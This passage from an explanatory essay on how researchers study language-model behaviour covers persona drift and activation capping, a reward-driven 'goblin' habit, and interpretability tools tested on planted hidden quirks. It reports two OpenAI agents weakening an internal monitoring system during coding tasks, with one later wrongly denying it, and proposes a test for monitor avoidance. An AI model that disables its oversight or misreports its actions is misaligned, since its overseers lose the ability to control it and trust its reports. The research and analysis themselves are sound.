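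The measurements only partly support the idea that a model "drifts" a little further with each turn. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just said, though earlier turns presumably shaped that message. Someone replaying one of these conversations should try editing the user's last message before they try deleting the first twenty messages.

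Distance from the assistant end is also an imperfect guide to harm. When the researchers gave Qwen, Gemma or Llama a role and then asked a harmful question, the correlation between the model's position and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

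The team's intervention limits how far the model can move. If h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis and τ is the lowest permitted position along it, the program replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. With v scaled to length 1 and τ = 5, an activation at position 7 stays as it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. An activation at position 3 moves up to 5. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, and apply it to 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

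On prompts that told a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent. It did not lower the models' scores on four benchmarks. The evidence that capping also helps with ordinary drift is a handful of conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages and the cap on. In one of them, the user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without the cap, Qwen told them, "You're not losing touch with reality." With it, Qwen discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour.

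These replays are good evidence that the axis influences such replies, because the user's messages stayed the same. They can't be used to estimate how often capping would help a real person, who would have responded differently to the more cautious replies. The conversations came from simulated users, and all three models are much smaller and older than those in the main commercial products. Lu and colleagues propose measuring the axis in deployed models while people use them. That would show whether real conversations drift as the simulated ones did, but only the developer could do this for a closed model.

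### A habit traced to its training

How a developer trained a model can also explain its behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) starts with users' complaints about a harmless habit and traces the habit to a probable cause in training.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's metaphors asked the company to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

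The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4. When OpenAI examined ChatGPT traffic, it found them concentrated among people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy supplied 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

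The system prompt could explain some of this, but not the increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined its training records. It compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with those words higher.

That did not explain the goblins in conversations without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from conversations with the prompt, where training rewarded it. Developers often train later models on text that earlier ones wrote, which could spread a habit further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example replies it had used to train GPT-5.5.

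This chain of evidence is persuasive, but the comparison of rewards doesn't show that the word "goblin" itself raised the score. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward signal was supposed to favour playfulness. A more direct test would be to replace "goblin" with a dull word in the same reply and score it again. The strongest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, though that would be expensive for such a minor quirk. OpenAI's account reports neither test.

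OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This confirms the setting had produced many of them, but not that the reward had taught the model the habit. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. This fits OpenAI's account of how the habit spread. Meanwhile, the company added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to limit the use of these words.

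An outside researcher could have noticed the goblins, counted them and shown that the Nerdy prompt brought them out. The remaining steps depended on private traffic and on training records that only OpenAI had.

### Incidents without an explanation

Developers also turn more serious observations into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that staff encountered while using a model built for long-running tasks, and that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with additional monitoring. A developer can use such a test to check whether a known failure has come back, even without an explanation for it, but the test may miss new failures.

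Three months later OpenAI disclosed two incidents it couldn't explain. On 20 October 2026 it reported that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for detecting misbehaviour while doing coding tasks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". One agent later wrongly denied what it had done.

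OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It was testing whether its models might tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* gives the alternative, that the agents were overzealous in following instructions. Both explanations fit both incidents, because an agent may remove a monitor either by taking an instruction too broadly or by using the instruction to justify avoiding monitoring.

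More observations of the same kind wouldn't show whether an agent is overzealous or tends to avoid monitoring, but a designed comparison could. Researchers could give agents many similar tasks in which a routine instruction might seem to cover one component of a program. In half the tasks, chosen at random, that component would be a monitor. In the rest, it would be something equally easy to remove but unrelated to oversight. An overzealous agent should remove both about equally often, while an agent that tends to avoid monitoring should remove the monitor more often. The two components would have to be equally important to the task, and the agents might still recognise the exercise as a test.

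### Behaviour and internals

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should begin with this kind of behavioural evidence, because interpretability needs hypotheses drawn from what models do in a variety of settings. They follow a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues, who made the same complaint about neuroscience and wrote that somebody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would hardly conclude that flight exists.

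The paper's more detailed example is about weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. When two of these fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals came mainly from other fish, while prey produced local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Their experimental method was sound, but they could learn which signals to use only by observing the fish.

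Friedman and Duede's discussion of language models concentrates on attempts to find beliefs in them. Researchers train a probe on a model's activations from true and false sentences, and if the probe can tell true from false in new sentences, they infer that the model represents truth. One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers added negation to the sentences. Later probes have done better, but Friedman and Duede think a deeper problem remains, because a probe that seems to track truth may equally be tracking "what experts widely believe".

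Current probes also cannot distinguish believing something from accepting it for a practical purpose, as a defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Philosophers hold that a belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas an acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the setting and the stakes and watch what the model does. Friedman and Duede list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools, and the accumulated context.

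The obvious reply is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the cause. OpenAI's October incidents are an example. One of Friedman and Duede's own examples has the same weakness. They describe research which found that a model's made-up text was measurably more like a story than its accurate text. A reader can use this as a warning sign without examining the model's internals, but it doesn't explain why the model made something up, which a developer would need to know to stop it.

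Friedman and Duede say that work on internals merits pursuit but isn't the largest part of the story, and they accept that conclusions about behaviour in one setting may not hold in another. Their argument is strongest as advice about where to start. The Assistant Axis study partly followed this advice by examining whether an internal direction could explain changes of character that people had already seen. But researchers have to look inside the model or accept uncertainty when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every setting they can think of.

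### When laboratory and field disagree

A behaviour seen in use doesn't always reappear in the laboratory. OpenAI's simulated ChatGPT produced "calculator hacking" only about a twentieth as often as the live product did. A researcher trying to reproduce a user's complaint there might have concluded that the user was mistaken. A failed reproduction can mean that the original observation was a fluke or that the laboratory left out whatever caused it.

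Methods for explaining behaviour can fail similarly when researchers move from laboratory cases to natural ones. Researchers usually test interpretability tools in "auditing games", where they fine-tune a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective, and measure whether an auditor finds it more easily with the tool. Several tools have done well in these games. Karvonen and colleagues tried three of them on the behaviours CHIVE had found.

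An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into a small number of labelled features. An agent read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could consult one of these tools up to five times, and in others it had only the transcript. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. CHIVE's investigator had thought all the "no" edits worth trying, so common sense alone wouldn't rule them out.

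None of the tools helped agents predict better than agents that had only read the transcript, for either model studied. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and when a strong model ran overnight to improve how the agents used the tools.

The tools' output almost always described both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent. The agents had to guess the cause from concepts that appeared near each other, and the output sometimes misled them.

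Planted quirks may be easier to find because researchers create them with narrow fine-tuning, which could leave a stronger trace than ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues note that results in these games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the model. Whatever the reason, success in finding planted quirks was a poor predictor of success in finding natural ones.

Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read the models' activations but not change them, because an agent that could steer a model could come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Their finding is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to discover causes, but it doesn't show how well researchers would do by intervening, as Lu and colleagues did with the cap.
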